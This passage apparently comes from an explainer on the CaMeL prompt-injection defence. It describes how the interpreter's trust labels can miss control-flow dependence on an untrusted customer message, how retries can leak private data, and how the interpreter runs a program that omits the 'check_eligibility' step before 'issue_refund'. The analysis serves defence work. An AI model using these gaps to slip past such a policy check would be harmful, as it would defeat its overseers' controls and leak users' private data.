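If the word "today" does not appear, the interpreter skips the last line and may keep treating `urgent` as trusted. But its value still depends on the customer's message, since a different message would have changed it. A policy that relies on the trusted label could then allow a call it should block. Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL can leak information when it retries after a failure, because whether the failure occurs may depend on private data.

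CaMeL also doesn't check whether the program is correct. Even without an attacker, the model may leave out `check_eligibility`, and the interpreter will run the program anyway. The shop would still need its own rule that applies before `issue_refund` runs.
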